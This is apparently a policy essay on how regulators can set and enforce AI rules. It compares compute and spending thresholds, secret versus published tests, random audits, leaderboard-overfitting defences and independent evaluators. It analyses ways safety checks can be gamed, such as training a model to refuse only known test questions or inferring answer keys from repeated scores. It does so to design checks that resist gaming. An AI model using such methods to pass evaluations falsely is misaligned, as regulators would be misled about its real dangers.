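They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. For this reason, American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, while it regulates medicines one product at a time. Some AI risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Neither would trigger a threshold set for individual models.

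Under the proposal, a developer would gain nothing by trimming one model's compute, because its duties would be the same at 9 × 10^24 FLOP as at 2 × 10^25. Legislators would also avoid two difficult drafting questions that a compute rule raises: whether a model that keeps learning after its release keeps adding to its compute total, and whether a small model should count if a larger, regulated one invented its architecture.

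But a spending threshold is also a notch. Ball's 2024 newsletter post in Hyperdimensional, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, makes a related argument. It points out that companies try to reduce compute even without a law, because it is a cost, whereas they generally want to grow. That is a good reason to prefer revenue to compute as a trigger, but it doesn't support using research spending, which is also a cost. Companies that want to grow may also still game a threshold, as French firms did when they declared 49 employees instead of 50.

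A company with $1.1 billion in research spending could get below $1 billion by moving some of the work into the next year or classifying it as product engineering. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so the spending total would depend on how officials judged the purpose of each project. The company could also split its research between two sister companies, unless legislators added a rule on affiliates, as California did.

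The leading developers could not plausibly do any of this. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute alone was about $9 billion in 2025, nine times the proposed threshold. Companies spending a little over $1 billion would be the most likely to game the threshold, but they would have to rearrange their whole research budget instead of one training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators to find changes in company spending easier to follow than changes in training methods, so the threshold should need fewer updates.

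Another company-based proposal, published by Lawfare, would make every frontier developer subject to a self-regulatory body whose rules have the force of law. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body could revise its rules faster than a legislature could. But someone would still have to define a frontier developer, and companies just outside that definition would have a strong incentive to stay outside it.

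### Certainty and discretion

Developers plan large training runs months in advance and need to know which duties those runs will trigger. A numerical threshold lets them budget for those duties, and it lets a small company find out which duties apply to it without expensive legal advice. It also protects developers from officials who want to favour one company or punish another. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer cannot know beforehand how to satisfy the government, and a court would struggle to determine whether officials had treated two companies equally.

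Certainty matters more as penalties rise. A fine of 3% of turnover is harder to justify if the company could not have known that the law applied to it. The Commission's procedures offer some protection. According to rules published on EUR-Lex, the Commission must open formal proceedings before it fines a developer, and the developer has a right to respond to the preliminary findings.

One argument for discretion is that nobody can list the dangers of future models in advance. Regulators who chose a number in 2023 could not account for training methods that appeared in 2024. An official with discretion can see how companies have adapted and respond to a new danger before legislators agree on a new definition. The American commerce secretary added this kind of discretion to a published limit when she threatened to restrict redesigned chips the next day. Discretion can also help developers.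 Without the right of rebuttal, a company with a large but harmless model could not escape the European duties.

The disagreement depends partly on how much one trusts the officials. Discretion works well if they are expert, independent and quick; otherwise a number is safer. It also depends on how fast a number goes out of date, because an outdated threshold produces more disputed cases and each rebuttal requires a judgment. If hundreds of models crossed 10^25 FLOP and half their developers filed rebuttals, the Commission would in practice be applying a standard, and each case would take the work that the rule was supposed to save.

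Abandoning numbers altogether would also be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that somebody would then have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could manage more easily than start-ups. If compute remains a first filter, only models above the threshold need testing. The final decision about those models then rests on judgment, but models below the threshold are excluded on compute alone.

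### Two models under each regime

In a hypothetical comparison, a small model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, while a large model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind the frontier. At 40% utilisation and an assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100 chip, their final training runs would cost about $13 million and $28 million, respectively.

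| Regime | Small dangerous model | Large weak model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates it | Extra duties from the moment it crosses the threshold, unless a rebuttal succeeds |
| California, SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Covered before training if the developer is large; otherwise never | Covered before training if the developer is large; otherwise never |
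| A standard based only on dangerous capability | Covered once someone finds the danger | Not covered, once tests show that it is weak |

The European presumption initially misclassifies both models. The developer of the large weak model must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold, possibly before training begins. It must then pay for evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity until the Commission accepts its arguments. The expense brings little benefit, but it is limited, and the developer has the evidence and the motive to end it.

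Nobody has the same motive to correct the mistake about the small dangerous model. Its developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials would probably learn of the danger from outside tests or an incident after release. They would then have to show that the model matched the most advanced ones, which the developer could dispute if the model's dangerous abilities only matched those of last year's frontier models.

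California's law costs neither developer anything for these models, because both are far below 10^26 operations. New York's law gives the same result for models trained from scratch, and so would Illinois's if it uses the same figure. The version that New York's legislature first passed could have covered the small dangerous model if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, because $13 million is well above the $5 million limit.

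Under company-based regulation, whether a small dangerous model is covered depends entirely on who trained it. A large developer would already have safeguards and inspections, with their cost spread over all its models. A start-up could spend ten times the cost of the final training run on the model and still be $870 million below the spending threshold.

Only a capability standard classifies both models correctly, and it can do so only after testing. Someone has to pay to test both, along with every similar model that turns out to be harmless. If the developer of the small dangerous model chooses weak tests or none, that model may fall outside this standard too.

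The European threshold might still cover the small dangerous model by accident, because later training by the model's own developer adds to the total. Slightly more than 1 × 10^24 FLOP of further training would put the model over the threshold.

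## Publishing or concealing what triggers a rule

A developer can aim for 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP only because it knows that the European threshold is 10^25. A regulator could prevent this by concealing any of four parts of a rule, and the case for secrecy is different for each.

| What the regulator conceals | What secrecy could prevent | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| That the rule exists | Very little | Nobody can comply with the rule |
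| Which indicators it uses | Developers replacing a counted input with an uncounted one | Developers don't know what to record |
| The threshold value | Developers stopping just short of it | Developers can't tell which duties a planned model will bring |
| The test items | Developers preparing a model for those questions | Outsiders can't find faulty questions |

A rule can't deter developers who don't know it exists, so it makes more sense to hide only the indicators that trigger it. Developers who didn't know that compute counted would have no legal reason to replace it with something else. But the regulator depends on developers' own records, and would reveal the indicator by asking for them.

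Hiding the exact threshold would make a developer's expected duties rise gradually with compute instead of jumping at a known point. Suppose developers know only that the threshold is between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with every value equally likely. A developer planning a run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP could cut its compute by 4%, to 10^25. If the threshold were publicly set at 10^25, this cut would remove the extra duties entirely. With a hidden threshold, it only lowers the chance of facing them from 60% to 50%. The threshold would probably not stay secret, though, because developers could narrow the range by seeing which models the regulator covers and which it leaves alone.

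The case for secrecy is strongest for test items. They are a sample from a much larger set of questions, and if a developer prepares only for those items, the score is a poor guide to performance on the rest. It is less clear whether a regulator should also hide the topics.

### Announced and unannounced tests

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies this choice by comparing school tests to speed checks. If police announce which roads they will patrol, drivers will slow down there and speed elsewhere. If police say nothing, drivers will either slow down everywhere or ignore the risk.

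In a simple version, a test covers five of 20 topics. Learning a topic takes a student 4 units of effort, and the student earns a reward for each tested topic they know. If the teacher announces the five topics, the student learns them whenever the reward for each is worth more than 4 units of effort. If the teacher doesn't announce them, each topic has a one-in-four chance of being on the test, so the expected reward for learning it is a quarter as large.

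| Reward per examined topic | Expected reward, unannounced | Topics learned, announced | Topics learned, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Concealment works better only when the reward is above 16, which is the cost of 4 divided by the one-in-four chance. Below that, a student facing an unannounced test has no reason to learn anything. A lower cost of learning lowers that threshold, so at a reward of 10, a student who can learn a topic for 2 instead of 4 will learn all 20. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning costly.

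For AI, the topics could be 20 kinds of misuse that a developer should guard against. An unannounced test could make a large developer guard against all 20 if failing would mean losing a valuable launch. A small developer with little to lose might do nothing unless the regulator named five of the 20.

### Uncertain rewards for different tasks

A regulator could also publish every topic but conceal how much each will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks, where only the worker knows which is easier. If the payment scheme is public, the worker concentrates on the easier task. A risk-averse worker who doesn't know which task will pay more is safer doing some of both.

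Suppose a contractor has ten weeks and can complete one unit a week of an easy task or 0.8 units of a hard one. If the client pays $1,000 per unit of either, the contractor does only the easy task and earns $10,000. Now suppose the client instead promises to toss a coin after the work is finished to decide which task earns $2,000 per unit and which earns nothing. Ten weeks of easy work would then earn $20,000 or nothing. If the contractor is risk-averse and values money in proportion to its square root, a common assumption, they spend about 5.6 weeks on the easy task and 4.4 on the hard one, and earn about $11,100 or $7,100.

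The client gets more balanced work, but the contractor values this gamble at only $9,000. The client would have to raise its rates by about 11% to leave the contractor as well off as before. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which opacity is better than a public scheme despite the added risk.

The result depends on risk aversion. A contractor who cared only about average earnings would still do only the easy task. Similarly, concealing the relative weight of cybersecurity and biology tests might not change the behaviour of a developer that can easily absorb a fine, but it could influence one whose next launch depends on the test results.

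### Publishing a rule that allows for gaming

A regulator may not need secrecy if it can predict how people will respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a decision rule, and Contestant, who knows the rule, can spend resources to change the information Jury sees. Jury wants to make the right decision about the original information, so it chooses a rule that will still work after Contestant has responded.

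Suppose a buyer wants only models with a true score of at least 60. Winning the contract is worth $10 million to a developer, and each artificial point costs $1 million, so developers will add up to ten points. With a cutoff of 60, models with true scores as low as 50 would pass. If the buyer publishes a cutoff of 70, the models that pass are exactly those with a true score of at least 60. However, honest developers whose models have true scores between 60 and 70 now have to inflate them to get a contract they deserve.

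The buyer also needs to know how much developers are likely to inflate their scores. If some can add 15 points and others only five, a model with a true score of 56 could pass a cutoff of 70 while one with a true score of 64 fails.

A compute threshold could account for trimming in the same way. If developers would cut compute by at most 20% to avoid the duties, a threshold of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every model that would otherwise have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

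Rules that combine many measurements are harder to design. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for cases where the cost of gaming splits into one part that depends on the original measurements and another that depends on the altered ones. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false, no efficient method can in general find even a rule that small changes would not improve.

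### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve has argued with banks for years over how much of its stress test to reveal. It published each year's hypothetical recession by mid-February and applied it to banks' balance sheets from the previous 31 December, so banks couldn't rearrange their assets in response. But it revealed only part of the models it used to estimate the resulting losses.

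Since 2020, the test has helped set each large bank's required capital. The stress capital buffer is roughly the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the hypothetical recession, plus a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its ratio falls from 12% to 9%, and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion. If it switches to assets whose losses the model underestimates and the ratio falls only to 9.5%, it needs $5 billion less capital without being any safer.

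In 2019, before the test had this role, the Fed tried a compromise. It announced that it would publish ranges of loss rates for groups of similar loans and estimated losses on portfolios of hypothetical loans (Federal Reserve, 2019). A bank could learn roughly how the models treated different borrowers without seeing the equations. In a later document, the Fed explained that full transparency had costs and that it wanted to keep the test dynamic and effective (Federal Reserve, 2019). According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, the Fed had worried that full disclosure would make the test a poorer guide to how banks would cope with unforeseen shocks.

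Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, complaining that it had "adopted in secret" models that produced changeable and unexplained capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. They claimed that the Fed should have invited public comment under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024). The court paused the case in 2025 while the Fed worked on changes. Both sides asked for a longer pause that October, as ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025) reported. The court appears not to have ruled on whether the secrecy was lawful.

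In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish almost everything about the models behind its bank stress test. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) covers 21 component models, with their equations, variables and coefficients. The Fed expected the public to trust the test more and outside experts to improve it. Banks would also be able to plan their capital and lending with fewer surprises. To make time for comments on each year's hypothetical recession, the Fed proposed moving the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September. If the draft scenario appears in October, as it did in 2025, banks will still see it too late to adjust the balance sheets being tested.

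Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would buy riskier assets where the models underestimated losses and use temporary hedges that would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. If many banks bought the same assets, they could all suffer losses together. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, creating what he called a "model monoculture". He expected banks to challenge only the errors that raised their requirements, so public comment would gradually weaken the test.

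Barr also calculated that new credit, market and operational risk models in the same package would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from the Fed's modelling choices, not from disclosure. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates and banks have a reason to make them optimistic.

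Banks and Barr disagree partly about whether uncertainty is useful. A bank that can't predict its capital requirement holds some extra as a precaution. Banks see the extra capital as money they could lend, while Barr sees it as protection in a crisis.

The Fed published the models with the proposal, before the public had commented on whether it should publish them. Barr pointed out that it could not reverse this. A regulator that is too secretive at first can disclose more later, but it cannot undo a disclosure until the models change.

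Because of the change, the test had little effect for a year. In February 2026, the Fed kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) because the frozen buffers no longer reflected banks' current risks. The Fed ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models, and Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed in June that the results would not change capital requirements.

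The final rules, announced on 30 September, kept the plan for yearly public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two new provisions came from public comments, which gives some support to the argument that outsiders can improve a test. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss (TNOnline). This may also limit gaming, because a bank that hedges against only one shock gains little if the other would hurt it more.

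We can't yet know whether Barr was right about gaming, because the first test that uses the published models to set capital requirements is due in 2027. Researchers could then check whether banks had moved into assets for which the Fed's models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. Barr would prefer to separate the test from binding capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. The Fed could then publish more with less risk of gaming, because a better result would save banks less money. But the Fed would need another way to set the requirements.

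### Public thresholds and hidden evaluations

An AI regulator could publish the legal threshold and the subjects it tests, but keep the test items private. For example, if the European Commission tests whether models above its compute threshold can help with cyberattacks, it can describe the abilities it is looking for without revealing the tasks.

Keeping test questions private also matters when a developer wants a low score. A developer that knew the exact questions in a biological weapons test could train its model to refuse only those questions. The model would then look safer than it was, because it could still answer similar ones.

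Government evaluators could go further and test a released model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling its developer. The developer would have no chance to prepare, and the evaluators would see the same safeguards as other customers. But they would still need the developer's cooperation to find dangers before release or to measure what the model would do with its safeguards removed.

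### Random audits

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the regulator has to rely on a well-chosen rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the missing element. The regulator can publish every part of the rule and still keep audits a surprise by concealing only whom it will check.

Suppose 40 small developers could each save €5 million by understating their training compute, and a regulator can audit eight of them a year. The maximum European fine is €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million. If the regulator chooses at random from all 40, each developer has a 20% chance of being audited. The expected fine for cheating is then at most €3 million, which is less than the €5 million saved, so all 40 would gain by cheating.

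The regulator could instead draw 20 names at random, announce them, and audit eight of them. For those 20, the chance of an audit rises to 40% and the expected fine to €6 million, which is enough to deter them. The other 20 still cheat, as they would have anyway. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, found that concentrating surveillance in this way can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

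For larger companies, the announcement is unnecessary. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, so a 20% chance of an audit gives an expected fine of €60 million. As in Lazear's model, the regulator should reveal where it will look when incentives are weak and conceal it when they are strong.

These figures are correct only if every audit of a false report detects it. If audits caught only half the false reports they examined, the expected fine in the announced group would fall back to €3 million. Auditors would therefore need reliable records of chip use, not just the developer's own calculation.

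### Fair notice, leaks and public scrutiny

A company that faces fines should be able to find out what the law requires. A regulator can publish the criteria, the scoring method and a few sample questions while withholding the actual test. A developer that fails could see the relevant questions in confidence, challenge any errors and take another test with different questions. Similarly, banks can ask the Fed to reconsider their capital buffers.

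Some companies also tend to learn secrets before others. An evaluator who helped write a test may later work for a developer, and large developers are more likely to be able to hire them. If the evaluator remembers 50 questions, that is half of a fixed 100-question test. If the regulator instead draws 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, only about five of the remembered ones will appear. Restricting job changes could also help, but it would make it harder for governments to recruit experts.

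Secrecy can also hide mistakes. OpenAI's auditors found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. A regulator could give independent reviewers confidential access to a private test and publish its items after retiring it. Outsiders would still learn of errors late, possibly after those errors had affected the regulator's decisions.

A regulator could allow some scrutiny earlier by adapting the Fed's use of invented loan portfolios. It could publish detailed results for several open-weight models that anyone can run, without publishing the questions. If a model that outsiders know to be weak in biology received a high danger rating, they would have a reason to challenge the test.

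Concealment can weaken deterrence if developers underestimate the risk of being caught. The regulator can publish the penalties and the number of audits it carries out, and report past violations once the cases are closed, without revealing which developer it will audit next. For small developers with weak incentives, the regulator may also have to announce its test topics, even though these developers will then prepare mainly for those topics.

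## Independent measurement and renewed test sets

Even a secret test becomes less reliable if developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose a tester holds out 1,000 questions so that developers cannot fit their models to them. Because the questions are only a sample, a model that would answer half of all such questions correctly will score within about 1.6 percentage points of 50% roughly two times in three. This margin applies only if nobody used earlier scores on the same questions to improve the model.

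A developer can infer answers from the scores without seeing the answer key. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a method for a test of yes-or-no questions. The developer submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet matches the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 questions, 100 random sheets yield a combined sheet that scores about 57%, and 500 sheets yield one that scores about 65%, though either would still score about 50% on new questions.

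On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. If the developer had fixed every submission before seeing any score, the error would grow only with √(ln k / n). With 1,000 questions and submissions fixed in this way, the usual formula limits the error, with 95% confidence, to 4.3 points for one submission and 7.3 points for the worst of 1,000.

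Reusing a test set can make its scores misleading, even when researchers are honest. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict labels on new data with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst trained on half the examples and held out the rest for testing, a common precaution. The analyst kept only measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule scored over 63% on the held-out half because the analyst had already used that half to choose the measurements.

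### Revealing less with each score

Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which answers questions about the held-out data while revealing as little as possible. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Calculate the average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, report only the training score.
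3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing new about the held-out items. In the simulation, reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

One version of the guarantee needs a number of held-out items proportional to

B × ln(m/β) / τ²

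where m is the number of questions the analyst may ask, B is the budget, τ is the permitted error and β is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of questions matters little because only its logarithm counts. But the constant in front is enormous. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 70 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the simulation and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. AI benchmarks with a few hundred items can borrow the method, but not the guarantee.

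Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where participants mainly need to know their best score so far. The organiser chooses a margin and publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than that margin. Published scores are rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the old score stays. With a margin of 1 point, submissions that score 70.0, 70.6, 71.4, 71.1 and 72.9 would appear as 70, 70, 71, 71 and 73. The participant never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first, so they can't use small accidental gains to guide later submissions.

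With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error after k submissions on a test of n questions is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). On a 10,000-question test, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard by ten, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12%. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many questions, while halving ordinary sampling error takes four times as many.

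Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, not that it was needed. Blum and Hardt suggest that many participants already behave as if the Ladder were in use, because they look only for clear improvements on their previous best.

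The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that tests ten private variants under separate labels, as Arena allows, in effect has ten accounts. The Ladder also limits only what a developer can learn from the scores, so it does not help if the developer has seen the questions.

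### Who holds the questions

Anyone who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Testers have handled this in different ways.

| Test | Who holds the items | Who runs the models | How often items change | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | New version about once a year | Items pass through outside servers |
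| ARC-AGI, private set | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle | With new versions | No known leak, but not used for commercial models |
| LiveBench | Its maintainers, who publish older questions | Its maintainers | Regularly, from recent material | New questions resemble old ones |
| SWE-rebench | Drawn from public software projects | Nebius, a cloud company | Continually | Automatic collection can admit faulty tests |
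| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI having access to a subset | Epoch AI | Major correction in June 2026 | Errors in 42% of problems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Public | Epoch AI | Unsolved problems, 17 of which now have solutions | Solutions become public |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private and private sets for ARC-AGI-2 contain 120 tasks each. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. To detect leaks, it compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. If models used to score higher on the public tasks and that advantage shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. The comparison is of little use for very strong models, because a model that solves nearly every task will score about the same on both sets.

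Small test sets also make the comparison noisy. With 120 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. ARC Prize accepts a new outside submission's score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other, so a legitimate entry could easily fail by chance.

ARC Prize used the private set more cautiously in its 2025 contest. Under the contest rules, it showed semi-private scores on the live leaderboard and scored entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed, so participants could not use their private-set scores to improve their entries.

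ARC Prize publishes results for commercial models within 30 days of their release. Its policy sets no deadline for models that are never released, so a developer could in principle see a poor result and release a different variant instead. ARC Prize says, however, that its tests are not a development tool. It tests only commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that paying customers push developers to build models that work outside the benchmark. A new company with a good model may therefore have to wait for a verified score.

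### When private questions are wrong

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI keeps almost all of them private and runs the tests itself. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the confirmed share was higher, at 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

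Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted the models' measured ability more than the comparison between them. A legal threshold set at a fixed score could have missed a model that would reach it on the corrected test.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a marketing agency, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, about 10 points above its old result. The original tier had 50 problems, and Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of them. If the old score was about 78%, the model must have matched the old key on at least eight of those 19, even if it got the other 31 right. Many corrections may have changed only the wording, which would explain the matches without a leak.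 But if Epoch compared models' old answers with the wrong answers in its old key, frequent matches would be strong evidence that the key had leaked.

The problems were private, so most outsiders could not check them the way OpenAI's auditors had checked SWE-bench Verified. Finding the errors therefore depended on Epoch's own review.

### Questions with a date

LiveBench and SWE-rebench use new questions rather than secret ones. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles. SWE-rebench collects recent bugs from public software projects and marks results where a model may have seen the fix. If a question appeared after a developer finished collecting training data, the answer cannot be in that data. But the developer can still practise on similar questions, and the tester usually has to rely on the developer to say when data collection ended.

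Unsolved problems offer stronger protection against leaked answers, because nobody has the answers yet. Epoch AI tests models on open mathematics problems from a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. A computer can check any proof written in the Lean programming language, so the test needs no answer key. People or models have solved 17 of the problems since the test began. As of 29 October, every model Epoch had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff before the first of those solutions. Later models may have been trained on the solutions, and nobody knows whether the remaining problems are within reach, so a score of 10% is hard to interpret on its own.

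### Joining an old test to a new one

A tester who replaces the questions also breaks the time series. If last year's best model scored 73% on the old test and this year's scores 50% on the new one, the new model may be worse or the new test may be harder. Testing companies solve this problem with anchor items, questions that appear on both versions. They then use item-response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together:

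chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. The same formula can treat a whole benchmark as a single item, in which case models that took both tests provide the link.

Suppose a = 1 and a third model took both tests, scoring 50% on the old one and 27% on the new. The new test must then be harder by about one unit. Last year's best model scored 73% on the old test, which puts its ability one unit above that test's difficulty. This year's best scored 50% on the new test, which puts its ability level with the new test's difficulty. The two models are therefore equally able, and the fall from 73% to 50% comes entirely from the harder questions.

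But a leak from the old test can distort results on the new one through the link between them. If the third model scored 73% on the old test only because it had seen the answers, the new test would appear two units harder instead of one. This year's model would then look a full unit better than last year's, even if nothing had leaked from the new test. Anchor items are especially likely to leak because testers have to keep using them after retiring the rest.

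The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks in this way, using the method of Ho and colleagues. They found that estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time, even though their method did not use models' release dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch can then add a new benchmark without moving those two points, although other models' scores may shift.

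*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many tests makes the resulting score harder to interpret. METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, a unit people understand, while a score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. A legislator who wanted to use such an index as a trigger would first have to find out what models with that score can do.

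### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Good test questions do not help if the marker has a reason to please the test-taker. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

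Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
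- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated some of those auditors' readings and found that 29% falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false values were just below it, the same kind of bunching that French firms produced at 49 employees. For particulates, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit, while standard audits reported only 7% of plants over it.

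Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

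Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they could not determine how much each contributed. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could still choose them. In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software that prevents auditors and the regulator from influencing who audits which plant.

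### Who pays AI evaluators

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once did. Some evaluators also receive money from developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch could check whether this access gives OpenAI's models an advantage by comparing the gap between their scores on that part and on the rest with the same gap for competitors' models. AI companies are among the donors to ARC Prize, which says that donors get no special access and no influence over results. Arena sells evaluation services to companies, including developers whose models it ranks. Public votes make it hard for Arena to favour a client directly, but Arena sets the rules for private testing and for how often each model appears. There is no public evidence that payments changed any of these groups' scores.

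In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. These evaluators would see much more than outside testers do. Anthropic's would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document, pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

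Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

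OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

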